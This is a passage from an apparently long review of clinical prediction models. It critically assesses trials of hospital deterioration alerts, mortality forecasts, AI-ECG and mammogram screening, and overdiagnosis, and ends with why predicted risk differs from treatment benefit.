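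Among sicker patients, the network's score also rose with heart rate and with a bedside warning score that nurses calculate from vital signs. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from drawing attention to patients who already looked ill. Lin and colleagues accept that the mechanism is still unexplained. Thirteen of the researchers could earn money from the algorithm's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals, which is another reason for independent researchers to repeat the trial. The trial compared alerts with no alerts, so it can't show whether explaining the forecasts would have made any difference.

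### CONCERN: forecasting from what nurses do

CONCERN, an early warning system developed at Columbia University and its partner hospitals, forecasts deterioration largely from nurses' behaviour. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may check vital signs every two hours when the ward only requires it every six, or withhold a scheduled heart drug because the pulse is slower than usual. These decisions appear in the patient's record, sometimes before the vital signs look alarming. The model uses gradient-boosted trees, not a neural network. Every hour, it uses the previous 24 hours of records to rate the patient's risk over the next 24 hours as green, yellow or red.

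*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested CONCERN in 74 hospital units in two American health systems. In this cluster-randomised trial, a computer assigned whole units rather than individual patients, with 37 units using CONCERN and 37 providing usual care for a year. In the CONCERN units, a coloured icon appeared on the patient list that nurses and prescribers see when they log in. The icon did not interrupt anyone's work, and the hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help, so staff had no new duty to respond.

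Staff could also double-click the icon for an explanation. Rossetti and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, describe a screen that listed the factors behind the score, with links to the clinical data for each. It also showed how the score had changed over up to 72 hours and how the patient compared with others in the hospital.

Rossetti and colleagues recorded 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays in the CONCERN group (0.55%) and 265 in 27,869 stays in the usual-care group (0.95%), so the raw death rate was 42% lower with CONCERN. Part of that gap arose because the usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only nine. After adjustment for time in intensive care, age, other illnesses and several other characteristics, the hazard of death was about 36% lower with CONCERN (hazard ratio 0.644, confidence interval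 0.532 to 0.778).

NEJM Clinician estimates one death avoided for every 250 patients, based on the raw difference in death rates. Applying the adjusted ratio to the usual-care death rate gives about one in 300. Patients in the CONCERN group also had a slightly lower risk of sepsis and shorter stays, averaging 6.6 days against 7.2. The paper reports an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 means 8.6%. The CONCERN group's risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher, which suggests that staff moved deteriorating patients sooner. Cardiac arrests did not differ significantly between the groups.

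The way the researchers counted deaths could exaggerate the benefit. They left out patients who received comfort care or an order not to resuscitate before any of the trial's outcomes occurred. Doctors often make these decisions after the patient has reached a CONCERN or usual-care unit. If red icons prompted more of these decisions, the CONCERN group's death count would have fallen even if no one lived longer.

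Rossetti and colleagues also counted a death only if it was the patient's first bad event, so they left out deaths that followed an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Since CONCERN increased these transfers, this rule would leave out more deaths in its group. By a rough calculation, the CONCERN group would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths at usual-care rates, but it had 505 and 181. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died, their deaths would account for less than half of the 133-death difference.

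Patients also moved between units, so some spent time in both groups. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient spent most of that 12-hour shift, and they dropped a planned analysis that compared whole units. Despite these problems, CONCERN provides the strongest evidence so far that showing clinicians a deterioration forecast can save lives. But a reduction of a third is surprisingly large for a coloured icon. Other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the exact figure.

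### Hospitals that compared without randomising

Several hospital systems have reported fewer deaths in non-randomised studies. Taj and colleagues review TREWS, a sepsis alert, and Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a group of hospitals in New Jersey, and Mount Sinai, in *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*, announced results from their own systems. Verma and colleagues (2024) studied CHARTwatch, used at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto.

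| System | Model | Who received the alert | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor, 19 hospitals | Logistic regression | Remote nurses, who reviewed the scores | Hospitals not yet using it | 16% lower adjusted risk of death within 30 days |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals | Logistic regression | Rapid response team | The same hospitals earlier | Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% |
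| CHARTwatch, one hospital | A flexible form of regression | Ward doctors and nurses | The same wards earlier | Non-palliative deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.6% |
| Mount Sinai, four units | Machine learning | Ward staff or rapid response team | Units where the alerts stayed hidden | 43% more likely to have care escalated; fewer deaths within 30 days |
| TREWS, five hospitals | Machine learning | The treating clinician, who had to confirm it | Patients whose alert was not confirmed promptly | 19% lower adjusted risk of death in hospital |

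The Epic Deterioration Index, which is separate from Epic's sepsis model, forecasts whether a hospital patient will die, have a cardiac arrest, move to intensive care or need the rapid response team (critical care staff who come to the bedside). The Hospitalist describes it as the most frequently used system of its kind. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores at seven hospitals and found that the index ranked patients by risk slightly less well than NEWS, a simple points score based on vital signs (c-statistics of 0.81 and 0.83).

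RWJBarnabas combined this modest forecast with staff training and new alerts in the record software. After a pilot at its main hospital, the group sent alerts for scores of 60 or more to the rapid response team, not to the patient's own doctor or bedside nurse, as Becker's Hospital Review reports. The share of high-risk stays with a response-team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier*, Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credits the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm", not the algorithm.

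The study of 23,132 patients compared the periods before and after these changes, so anything else that changed could also have affected deaths. The raw figures correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death, which shrank to 18% once the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk. Differences they did not measure could account for more of the fall. If nurses recorded observations more often after the rollout, additional mildly ill patients might also have been classed as "high-risk", which would have lowered the death rate in that category even if no one's care had improved.

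*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a Stanford study of the same index, uses a better comparison, between patients just above the alert threshold and patients just below it. When an alert fired, nurses and doctors followed an agreed routine. Patients with almost identical scores should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference at the threshold probably comes from the alert and the staff's response. The alert was associated with a 10.4-point fall in the percentage of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the analysis included only 963 patients. According to The Hospitalist, deaths did not fall.

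The Stanford team treated fewer rapid response calls as a good result, whereas the plan at RWJBarnabas included more calls. A call can mean that staff noticed a problem early or that they failed to prevent it. Outcomes like this are hard to interpret without also knowing how many patients died.

In Verma and colleagues' before-and-after study of CHARTwatch, non-palliative deaths fell by about a quarter, after adjustment, on the general medicine wards that used the system. They also fell a little on other wards in the same hospital that did not use it, which shows why a comparison group matters in this kind of study. The difference between the two changes was small enough to be due to chance. The number of non-palliative deaths can also fall if doctors move more dying patients to palliative care.

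At Mount Sinai, doctors and nurses in some units received the alerts, while those in other units kept using the standard criteria for calling the response team. The study included 2,740 patients but only four units, so the effect of the alerts is hard to separate from differences between the units' patients and staff. The COVID-19 pandemic also ended the study early. Kaiser's study is stronger because hospitals adopted the system at different times, so the researchers could compare patients from the same period. Hospitals that started earlier may still have differed from those that started later.

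The TREWS study has the most serious problem, because every patient in the main comparison had an alert. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis, comparing those whose clinician promptly confirmed the alert with those whose clinician did not. The result is therefore better evidence for responding quickly to sepsis than for installing TREWS. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. A clinician may respond quickly because the ward is quiet, or because the sepsis is obvious and easy to treat, while a patient with confusing symptoms and several other illnesses may get a slower response and be more likely to die anyway. The researchers adjusted for measured differences, but they could not measure everything a clinician notices at the bedside.

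### When the forecast changed nothing

In some trials, clinicians received a good forecast but patients' outcomes did not improve. The clearest recent example is MARS-ED, a randomised trial in the emergency department of a Dutch hospital. It tested RISKINDEX, a machine learning model that forecasts death within 31 days from age, sex and routine blood tests. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), physicians had access to the score for 644 patients but not for another 659. In each group, 45 patients died, and admissions, intensive care use and length of stay were similar.

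The forecast was good, with a c-statistic of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the physicians' own answers to three questions about how ill the patient was. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, the trial's protocol, gives somewhat higher values, 0.88 to 0.98, for earlier tests in three other hospitals. But the physicians changed their treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients. They saw the score after they had assessed the patient and drawn up a preliminary plan, and a high score was not linked to any particular action. The score differed from what they had expected in about half of cases, so they had many opportunities to reconsider. The subgroup of physicians who rated the score's added value typically rated it low.

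*Explainable Machine Learning Models for Rapid Risk Stratification in the Emergency Department*, written by RISKINDEX's developers, had presented the score as explainable, so opacity is not an obvious reason for the result. MARS-ED was too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths, but it is good evidence that showing physicians a mortality score late in their assessment changes their plans very little.

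REVEAL-HF, a randomised trial at four Yale-affiliated centres, tested a longer-range forecast and had a similar result. Alerts in the electronic record showed clinicians the one-year risk of death for patients in hospital with heart failure. 2 Minute Medicine reports that 27.1% of patients in the alert group and 26.1% in the control group died within a year, and that prescriptions and palliative care referrals did not differ between the groups. Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, told The Hospitalist that accurate prognosis alone may not improve decisions, and that many clinicians may have ignored the alerts. In a passage quoted by AJMC, the researchers suggest that the information might have helped some patients, but too few for the trial to detect the benefit.

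The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that an automated version of NEWS, an older warning score, also failed to reduce deaths or unplanned intensive care transfers at Duke's hospital, and that it gave nurses severe alarm fatigue.

The contrast with RWJBarnabas suggests that what staff do with a forecast matters at least as much as its accuracy. RISKINDEX ranked patients well but came with no set response, while the Epic Deterioration Index ranked them less well but brought critical care staff to the bedside. Taj and colleagues similarly stress who receives alerts and how they act on them. But the response doesn't always have to be compulsory. CONCERN reduced deaths with an icon that staff were free to ignore. One plausible reason is that its forecast covered the next 24 hours and reached the whole team throughout the patient's stay, when there was still time to act, whereas a one-year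 risk of death from heart failure doesn't point to any particular action that day.

All these studies therefore test a forecast together with whatever staff did in response. To find out what the forecast adds, researchers would need a comparison group of patients who get the same response without the forecast. For example, one set of wards could send the response team to the patients with the highest model scores, and another set could send it equally often to patients chosen by vital signs alone. If patients in both sets did equally well, that would suggest the model adds little when a team is already responding to vital signs.

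Rossetti and colleagues suggest that showing the factors behind a CONCERN score may have helped persuade doctors who would otherwise have waited for abnormal vital signs. But every CONCERN unit had both the icon and the explanation screen, so only a trial that gave some units the icon alone could show whether the explanations prevented any deaths. None of the studies above randomised explanations, so the fall in deaths is not evidence that explanations help.

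### Forecasts of death as a reason to talk

A forecast of death can also prompt a doctor to ask what a patient wants from their remaining time. The aim is care that fits the patient's wishes, so the number of deaths is the wrong measure of success. Forecasting survival is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. Oncologists recognise in advance fewer than half of the patients who die within the next 6 to 12 months, and most people with cancer die without a recorded conversation about their goals.

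Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested a way to prompt serious illness conversations, which are structured discussions of what a patient understands and values, at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. A machine learning model used coded data from patients' records to forecast death within 180 days. Each week, 78 clinicians received a link to a list of up to six patients with upcoming appointments who had the highest forecast risk, provided it was at least 10%. The list described them as patients who might benefit from such a conversation. On the morning of the appointment, clinicians who had not opted out got a text message reminder. A weekly email also compared each clinician's number of conversations with that of colleagues.

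The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic starts without the intervention and adopts it at a randomly chosen time. Among high-risk patients, clinicians recorded conversations at 3.6% of appointments before the intervention and 15.2% after it, an adjusted increase of 11.6 percentage points. Conversations also became more common with patients the model had not flagged, perhaps because the reminders prompted clinicians to think about prognosis more generally.

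Manz and colleagues can't say which part of the package worked, but they suspect the opt-out reminders. The trial's design supports them, because clinicians had already received weekly emails comparing them with their colleagues for about a year, so the main additions were the list and the text messages. As the researchers describe it, the list contained patients' identities and any earlier conversations but no reasons for the forecasts, so clinicians changed what they did without an explanation from the model. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* sets out the researchers' plan for a later trial, which would separate some of the components by randomising prompts to clinicians, prompts to patients, both or neither.

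*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the original trial for 40 weeks, covering 20,506 patients. The increase in conversations lasted. They took place at 13.5% of appointments with high-risk patients, up from 3.4% before the intervention. Among patients who died, 7.5% had received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days, compared with 10.4% before the intervention. Hospice enrolment, time in hospice, intensive care use in the last month and deaths in hospital did not change significantly.

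The fall in late chemotherapy is encouraging but uncertain. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.25 implies a much bigger effect than the raw percentages do, and it depends on only 24 treated patients in the control period. Among the patients the model had flagged, the fall was not statistically significant. Every clinic had the intervention by week 17, so most of the later follow-up had no comparison clinics. The researchers did not measure patients' quality of life or distress, although improving these is the main reason to have these conversations.

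A doctor might also treat a forecast of death as a reason to withhold care. Only 35.2% of the flagged patients had died by the end of follow-up, so an oncologist who took a flag to mean that a patient was dying would have been wrong about roughly two in three. The model also never flagged 44% of the patients who died. A 10% threshold makes sense for prompting a conversation, which does little harm if the patient goes on to live for years, but it would be far too low for stopping a treatment that might work, because the patient could die without it.

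The trial's measures could not have detected whether doctors wrongly gave up on treatable patients, because they recorded late chemotherapy only among patients who died. If such a patient had died sooner without chemotherapy, the case would have counted as an improvement, and the death would have seemed to confirm the forecast. There is no sign that this happened, but to check, researchers would have to compare survival between patients whose doctors received prompts and those whose doctors did not, and ask patients whether their care matched what they wanted.

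## Can forecasts of disease onset decide who gets tested and treated?

A warning that a hospital patient may deteriorate tonight can lead directly to bedside action. A forecast of disease, however, often concerns someone who feels well. It helps only if the model flags the person, a doctor orders a test that can confirm the disease, the test leads to a diagnosis, and treatment then prevents harm.

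Some people drop out at every step between being flagged by a model and benefiting from treatment. In an invented example, a model flags 1,000 people and half of them get tested. A fifth of those tested have the disease, 80% of those diagnosed take the treatment, and the treatment prevents a heart attack or stroke in one in ten of the people who take it. Eight of the 1,000 benefit, while 400 have a test that finds nothing. The evidence for each use of these forecasts stops at a different step.

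| Use of the model | Evidence | Furthest step shown | Effect on patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG alerts for weak heart pumping | Randomised trials | More diagnoses | Simulated, not measured |
| ECG alerts for advanced liver disease | Randomised trial | More diagnoses | Not measured |
| ECG alerts for atrial fibrillation | Randomised trial | More treatment | No significant difference in strokes or deaths |
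| Choosing emergency patients for heart attack tests | Past records | Flag | Indirect evidence that testing more high-risk patients saves lives |
| Mammogram scores for faster care | Prospective, not randomised | Faster diagnosis | Not measured |
| Mammogram scores for choosing who has an MRI | Randomised trial | Cancers that mammography missed | Results submitted for publication in April 2026 |
| CT scores for lung cancer | Past scans | Flag | Not measured |

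### Finding disease that is already there

Many models described as predicting disease are built to detect disease that is already present but undiagnosed. A test can show right away whether such a model is correct about a patient. If the disease has not begun, no test can yet confirm the prediction, and the doctor has to decide whether to try to prevent the disease or keep monitoring the patient for it.

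EAGLE, a trial at the Mayo Clinic in the American Midwest, tested a neural network that screens ordinary ECGs for a low ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. People with a low ejection fraction may have no symptoms, and drugs can delay heart failure. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* describes how Mayo researchers trained the network on data from 44,959 patients who had had both an ECG and an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures the ejection fraction.

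The EAGLE researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to receive the network's results or to give usual care. The 22,641 patients had no history of heart failure and were having a routine ECG. Within 90 days, doctors had diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients whose teams received the results and 1.6% of those under usual care, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). That is about one extra diagnosis for every 200 ECGs.

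Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, follow the same patients through to their echocardiogram results, using a stricter limit of 40% for low ejection fraction. The network flagged 692 patients in the alert group. Of these, 343 (50%) had an echocardiogram, and 78 of those scans showed a low ejection fraction. In the control group, where doctors did not see the flags, 38% of flagged patients had a scan. About 22% of the scans in flagged patients were positive in both groups, so the alerts led doctors to scan more people without lowering the yield.

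*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes a system that sent doctors emails suggesting an echocardiogram for flagged patients, with follow-up emails if the doctor neither ordered one nor gave a reason. Half of the flagged patients still had no echocardiogram.

Treatment was the step with the best follow-through, since 95% of diagnosed patients got at least one relevant prescription. But EAGLE did not measure whether they avoided heart failure or lived longer. Thao and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the benefit, and found an average gain equivalent to about five days in full health per person screened, at an extra cost of $386. The simulation assumes that people found through an ECG benefit from treatment as much as people in earlier drug trials did, which is plausible, but EAGLE did not test it.

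*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested similar alerts on hospital wards in Taiwan. According to the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, ward doctors using the alerts also found more cases, mainly because they called in cardiologists more often. The review notes that neither trial was designed to show a benefit to patients.

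The Mayo Clinic also tested ECG screening for advanced liver disease, which often causes no symptoms until the damage is irreversible. Scarring in the liver can affect the heart, and *Mayo Clinic's Convolutional neural network detects and estimates severity of cirrhosis using ECG findings* describes a network that detects the resulting ECG changes. *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis* (Boateng and Duong, 2026) summarises the trial, which randomised 98 care teams and included 15,596 adults. A Mayo Clinic press release gives 11,513 patients and 248 clinicians. Within 180 days, doctors diagnosed advanced liver disease in 1.0% of the alert group and 0.5% of the control group.

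The network flagged about 17% of patients, far more than in EAGLE. Among those flagged, 4.4% of the alert group and 1.1% of the control group were diagnosed, or one extra diagnosis for every 30 flagged patients. Doctors did not follow every alert and might have found more cases if they had. The diagnoses came from non-invasive tests, which can misclassify borderline patients.

David Rushlow, a family doctor and co-author, says in the Mayo release that the technology may have saved some lives. The trial did not report deaths or liver failure, so it cannot show whether that is true. The researchers plan to follow the newly diagnosed patients for two years. To learn whether screening helped, they would also need to follow the control group, because earlier diagnosis lengthens the time between diagnosis and death even if treatment does nothing.

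Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form, and anticoagulant drugs reduce the risk that a clot will cause a stroke. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025) reports a Taiwanese trial that randomly assigned 233 doctors who were not heart specialists to work with or without alerts from a neural network. The network found untreated atrial fibrillation in 520 of their 17,817 patients. Among these 520, 23.3% of those whose doctors received alerts got an anticoagulant within 90 days of leaving hospital, compared with 12.0% of the others. Diagnoses also rose with alerts, but strokes, cardiovascular deaths and deaths from any cause did not differ significantly between the groups.

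The alerts led to only about 31 more people taking anticoagulants, too few for any drug to measurably change the number of strokes, so this result does not show that the alerts were useless. Serious bleeding, the main danger of these drugs, was not among the trial's listed outcomes, so the finding also does not show whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

In another trial, some of the people invited for testing did not get tested. *Undertaking multi-centre randomised controlled trials in primary care* describes PULsE-AI, in which a machine learning model searched the medical records of 23,745 people in England for signs of undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. Researchers invited the high-risk people in one group to a clinic for an ECG, followed by two weeks of home monitoring if it was normal. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports no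 significant gain in diagnoses overall, but more diagnoses among people who had the tests. The overall result is the fairer comparison because people who accept an invitation may differ from those who don't.

### Testing too much and too little for heart attacks

These trials aimed to find more disease, but doctors can also use forecasts to decide which tests to drop. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examined 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital to see whether doctors tested the right patients for a heart attack (a new blockage in an artery that supplies the heart). The tests were a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard, and catheterisation, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the arteries.

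The model combined gradient-boosted trees with a penalised regression, so it was not a neural network. It used 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived. It estimated the chance that a test would lead to a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) or bypass surgery. The researchers ran it on past records, so no doctor saw the forecasts.

Overtesting was fairly easy to check because tested patients have results. Among patients whose data weren't used for training, about 1% of tests in the lowest-risk tenth led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated that 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

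Undertesting is harder to prove. Doctors left many patients with high predicted risk untested, but they had information the model lacked, such as how the patient looked. Some of this information clearly mattered, because adding ECG recordings to the model lowered the estimated risk for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had one. A hospital that relied on the original forecasts alone would have tested too many people.

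Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients. Under common clinical rules, doctors should consider a test if the risk of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days is 2% or more. Among untested patients in the two highest of ten risk groups, the rate was 8.3%. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, it was still 4.3%. Doctors probably missed the danger in this last group, because even if they had judged the patients too frail for treatment, they would have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

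The researchers also used a natural experiment, since some shifts of emergency staff tested more patients than others and patients did not choose their shift. On average, more testing made no significant difference to patients. But in the highest-risk fifth, patients who arrived on the shifts that tested most were about 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the shifts that tested least, a reduction of a third.

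That effect looks too big to come from testing alone. In an example from the paper, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of the highest-risk patients who arrived on a Monday evening, and the lowest-testing shifts tested 16.8%. If that gap is typical, nearly every extra test would have had to save a life. The variation between shifts is much larger in another of the paper's estimates, which makes the result less extreme. Even then, chance or other differences in care could explain part of it. The study gives good evidence that doctors tested some of the wrong people, but a trial is needed to show whether giving doctors the forecasts corrects this.

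### Forecasting cancer from a scan

Detection and forecasting overlap because a model can pick up early signs of a disease before the standard test does. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiogram Predicted Left Ventricle Diameter as an Independent Risk Factor* describes patients whose ECG suggested that their heart was pumping weakly, although their echocardiogram was normal. These patients, who were apparent false positives, had a higher risk of weak pumping later.

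The same ambiguity affects cancer screening. Mirai is a neural network that uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports c-statistics of 0.76 to 0.81 for Mirai in tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. But *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* explains that Mirai's training data included cancers that radiologists found at screening as well as cancers that appeared between screenings. A high score may therefore reflect a tumour that is already on the image.

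This seems to have happened often when a team from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used Mirai at a hospital that serves poorer patients. The model scored 4,145 mammograms as they were taken and flagged 525. According to HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026), 100 of the flagged women agreed to faster care, and the cancer rate among them was 60 per 1,000, compared with 2.3 per 1,000 in women who were not high-risk. The time to biopsy fell by 87%.

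Radiologists would have read these mammograms anyway, so the forecasts made the process faster but didn't give the women an extra chance of detection. The study included six cancers and didn't assign women randomly, so it can't show whether the speed improved survival. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* reports that the team set the threshold to flag the top 10% of earlier local mammograms, but it flagged almost 13% of the new ones.

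A more ambitious use is to offer another scan to women whose mammogram looked normal. Strand (2026), in *Forskningsrapport*, describes ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial he leads at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Its AI tool estimates a woman's underlying risk, how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and whether the image has suspicious signs. The researchers invited women whose scores were in the top 6.9% and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to have an MRI or not. The 559 MRI scans found 36 cancers, or 64 per 1,000. An earlier Dutch trial that chose women by breast density, the usual criterion, found 16.5 per 1,000.

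The tool is clearly good at finding women with missed cancers, although different populations may explain part of the gap between the trials. Judging whether the extra MRI helps requires the comparison with women who did not have one. The main outcome is the number of advanced cancers within 27 months, defined as cancers that appear between screenings, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes. In April 2026, Strand submitted those results for publication.

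The evidence for using Mirai to choose who gets extra imaging still comes from past scans. AJMC (2026) reports a study of about 123,000 mammograms in which selecting women by breast density would have sent 41.4% of them for more imaging, compared with 22.7% using Mirai. The smaller group selected by Mirai included slightly more of the cancers (49.1% versus 46.0%). Better selection is useful only if the extra imaging helps, and the researchers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), note that a US expert panel considers the evidence insufficient to recommend an extra MRI or ultrasound for women with dense breasts and a normal mammogram. *UCSF's Mirai-MRI*, a trial of MRI for women with high Mirai scores, has no comparison group, so it can measure how many cancers the scans find but not whether finding them helps.

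Research on lung cancer is at an earlier stage. *Sybil* (2023) presents a neural network that forecasts lung cancer from a single low-dose CT scan alone. Mass General reports a c-statistic of 0.92 for cancer within one year and 0.75 over six years. The drop suggests that Sybil does best when a tumour is already present or about to appear. *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?* (Hall, 2025) describes a study of 18,057 people in which the one-year c-statistic was 0.91, but other results were mixed.

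Sybil seems to detect more than obvious tumours. In a mostly Black group of patients, its results remained strong after researchers excluded cancers diagnosed within three months of the scan, according to ecancer's *Study validates AI lung cancer risk model Sybil in predominantly Black population* (2025). Doctors could use such scores to bring high-risk people back sooner and let low-risk people wait longer, but they first need to know how many diagnoses a longer wait would delay. FindATrial's *Precision lung cancer screening using AI risk scores and blood biomarkers* describes a planned study of Sybil in 2,500 people, but the study is not randomised.

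### The harms of looking for disease

Finding more disease can do harm even when every diagnosis is correct, because some of the diseases found would never have caused symptoms or death. This is called overdiagnosis. These patients get the worry and the side effects of treatment without any benefit. Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, because they cannot know what would have happened without treatment.

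Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis by following both groups of a randomised trial for years. Suppose MRI finds 36 cancers at first and only 10 appear in an equally large comparison group. If the scans merely found cancers early, the comparison group should catch up as its own cancers cause symptoms or show up at later screenings. Any gap that remains is a measure of overdiagnosis. In ScreenTrustMRI, five of the 36 cancers had not spread beyond the milk ducts, which makes them more likely to be harmless. Most of the others were small but invasive. That is encouraging, though some small invasive cancers also never cause harm.

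Overdiagnosis is a particular concern when screening picks up milder disease. In the liver trial, doctors found some scarring in 8.4% of flagged patients in the alert group, nearly twice the number with advanced disease. Some of these people may stop the damage by losing weight or drinking less, but others would never have become ill.

The burden of follow-up tests is easier to count. In ScreenTrustMRI, 95 of the 559 women needed further checks after their MRI. Of these, 71 had a biopsy, and half of the biopsies found cancer. The other 24 faced repeat scans for up to two years. A better model could reduce this burden for lung nodules, which are small, usually harmless spots on a CT scan. The radiologists' society RSNA reports that a neural network classified 68% of benign nodules as low risk while catching every cancer diagnosed within a year, compared with 47% for an established risk model.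 This result also came from past scans.

A low score can do harm by giving false reassurance. In EAGLE's alert group, the network had not flagged 24 of the 102 patients found to have an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Doctors in this group didn't seem to rely on negative results, since they scanned unflagged patients about as often as the control group's doctors did (17.3% and 17.0%). The danger would be greater if a clinic used low scores to cancel tests or lengthen the time between screenings. In the Mirai density study, about half of the cancers were in women Mirai would not have selected for extra imaging. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* advises caution about longer intervals because evidence is still limited on fast-growing cancers, for which a delay could matter most.

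Delphi-2M and Curiosity can forecast many diseases that no treatment prevents. A forecast might still help if closer monitoring would catch the disease when treatment works better. Otherwise, learning of a high risk mainly makes a healthy person worry for longer. Some people would still want to know so that they could plan their work, money or care. A doctor should ask patients whether they want to know before running the forecast, because they can't choose not to know once they have seen the result.

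## Why does a high risk not say which treatment will help?

A forecast gives only the patient's risk under usual care. A treatment effect is the difference between the risk with the treatment and the risk without it, for the same kind of patient. A patient may have a high risk that no treatment changes much, or a modest risk that a treatment nearly halves.

Suppose a clinic has two patients who could have the same treatment (the numbers are invented).

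| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 40% | 10% |
| Share of that risk the treatment removes | One twentieth | Two fifths |
| Risk with treatment | 38% | 6% |
| Benefit | 2 percentage points | 4 percentage points |

If the clinic can treat only one of the two patients, it would choose A if it ranked them by risk and B if it ranked them by benefit. Treating 100 patients like B would prevent four events, compared with two for 100 patients like A. The net benefit calculation doesn't reflect this difference because it counts treatment as equally beneficial for every patient who would otherwise have the event.

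Ranking patients by risk is still reasonable if the treatment removes a similar share of everyone's risk and does everyone about the same harm, because the benefit then rises with the risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cholesterol-lowering drugs, which doctors expect to help people at high cardiovascular risk more than people at low risk. The shares don't have to be equal. Since A's risk is four times B's, A would gain more than B if the treatment removed more than a tenth of A's risk. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's emergency department study, the benefit of extra heart attack testing appeared in the highest-risk patients, so risk was probably a good guide there. Risk is a poor guide if the sickest patients are beyond help, or if a group's risk is low only because doctors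 already treat it well.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. The models forecast each patient's probability of death, and the plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics. Neural networks were the most accurate, with a c-statistic of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

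The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) notes in a later talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of asthma patients die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they don't, and 95% of them get it. Their overall death rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%, well below the 11% for all patients in the dataset Caruana and colleagues used. A forecast of 6% would be correct under usual care, even though intensive care lowers these patients' risk by 20 percentage points.

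If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they could have sent asthma patients home as low-risk. Those patients would have lost the care that kept their risk low, and more of them would probably have died. The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern as the readable rules, and judged the networks too dangerous to use on patients.

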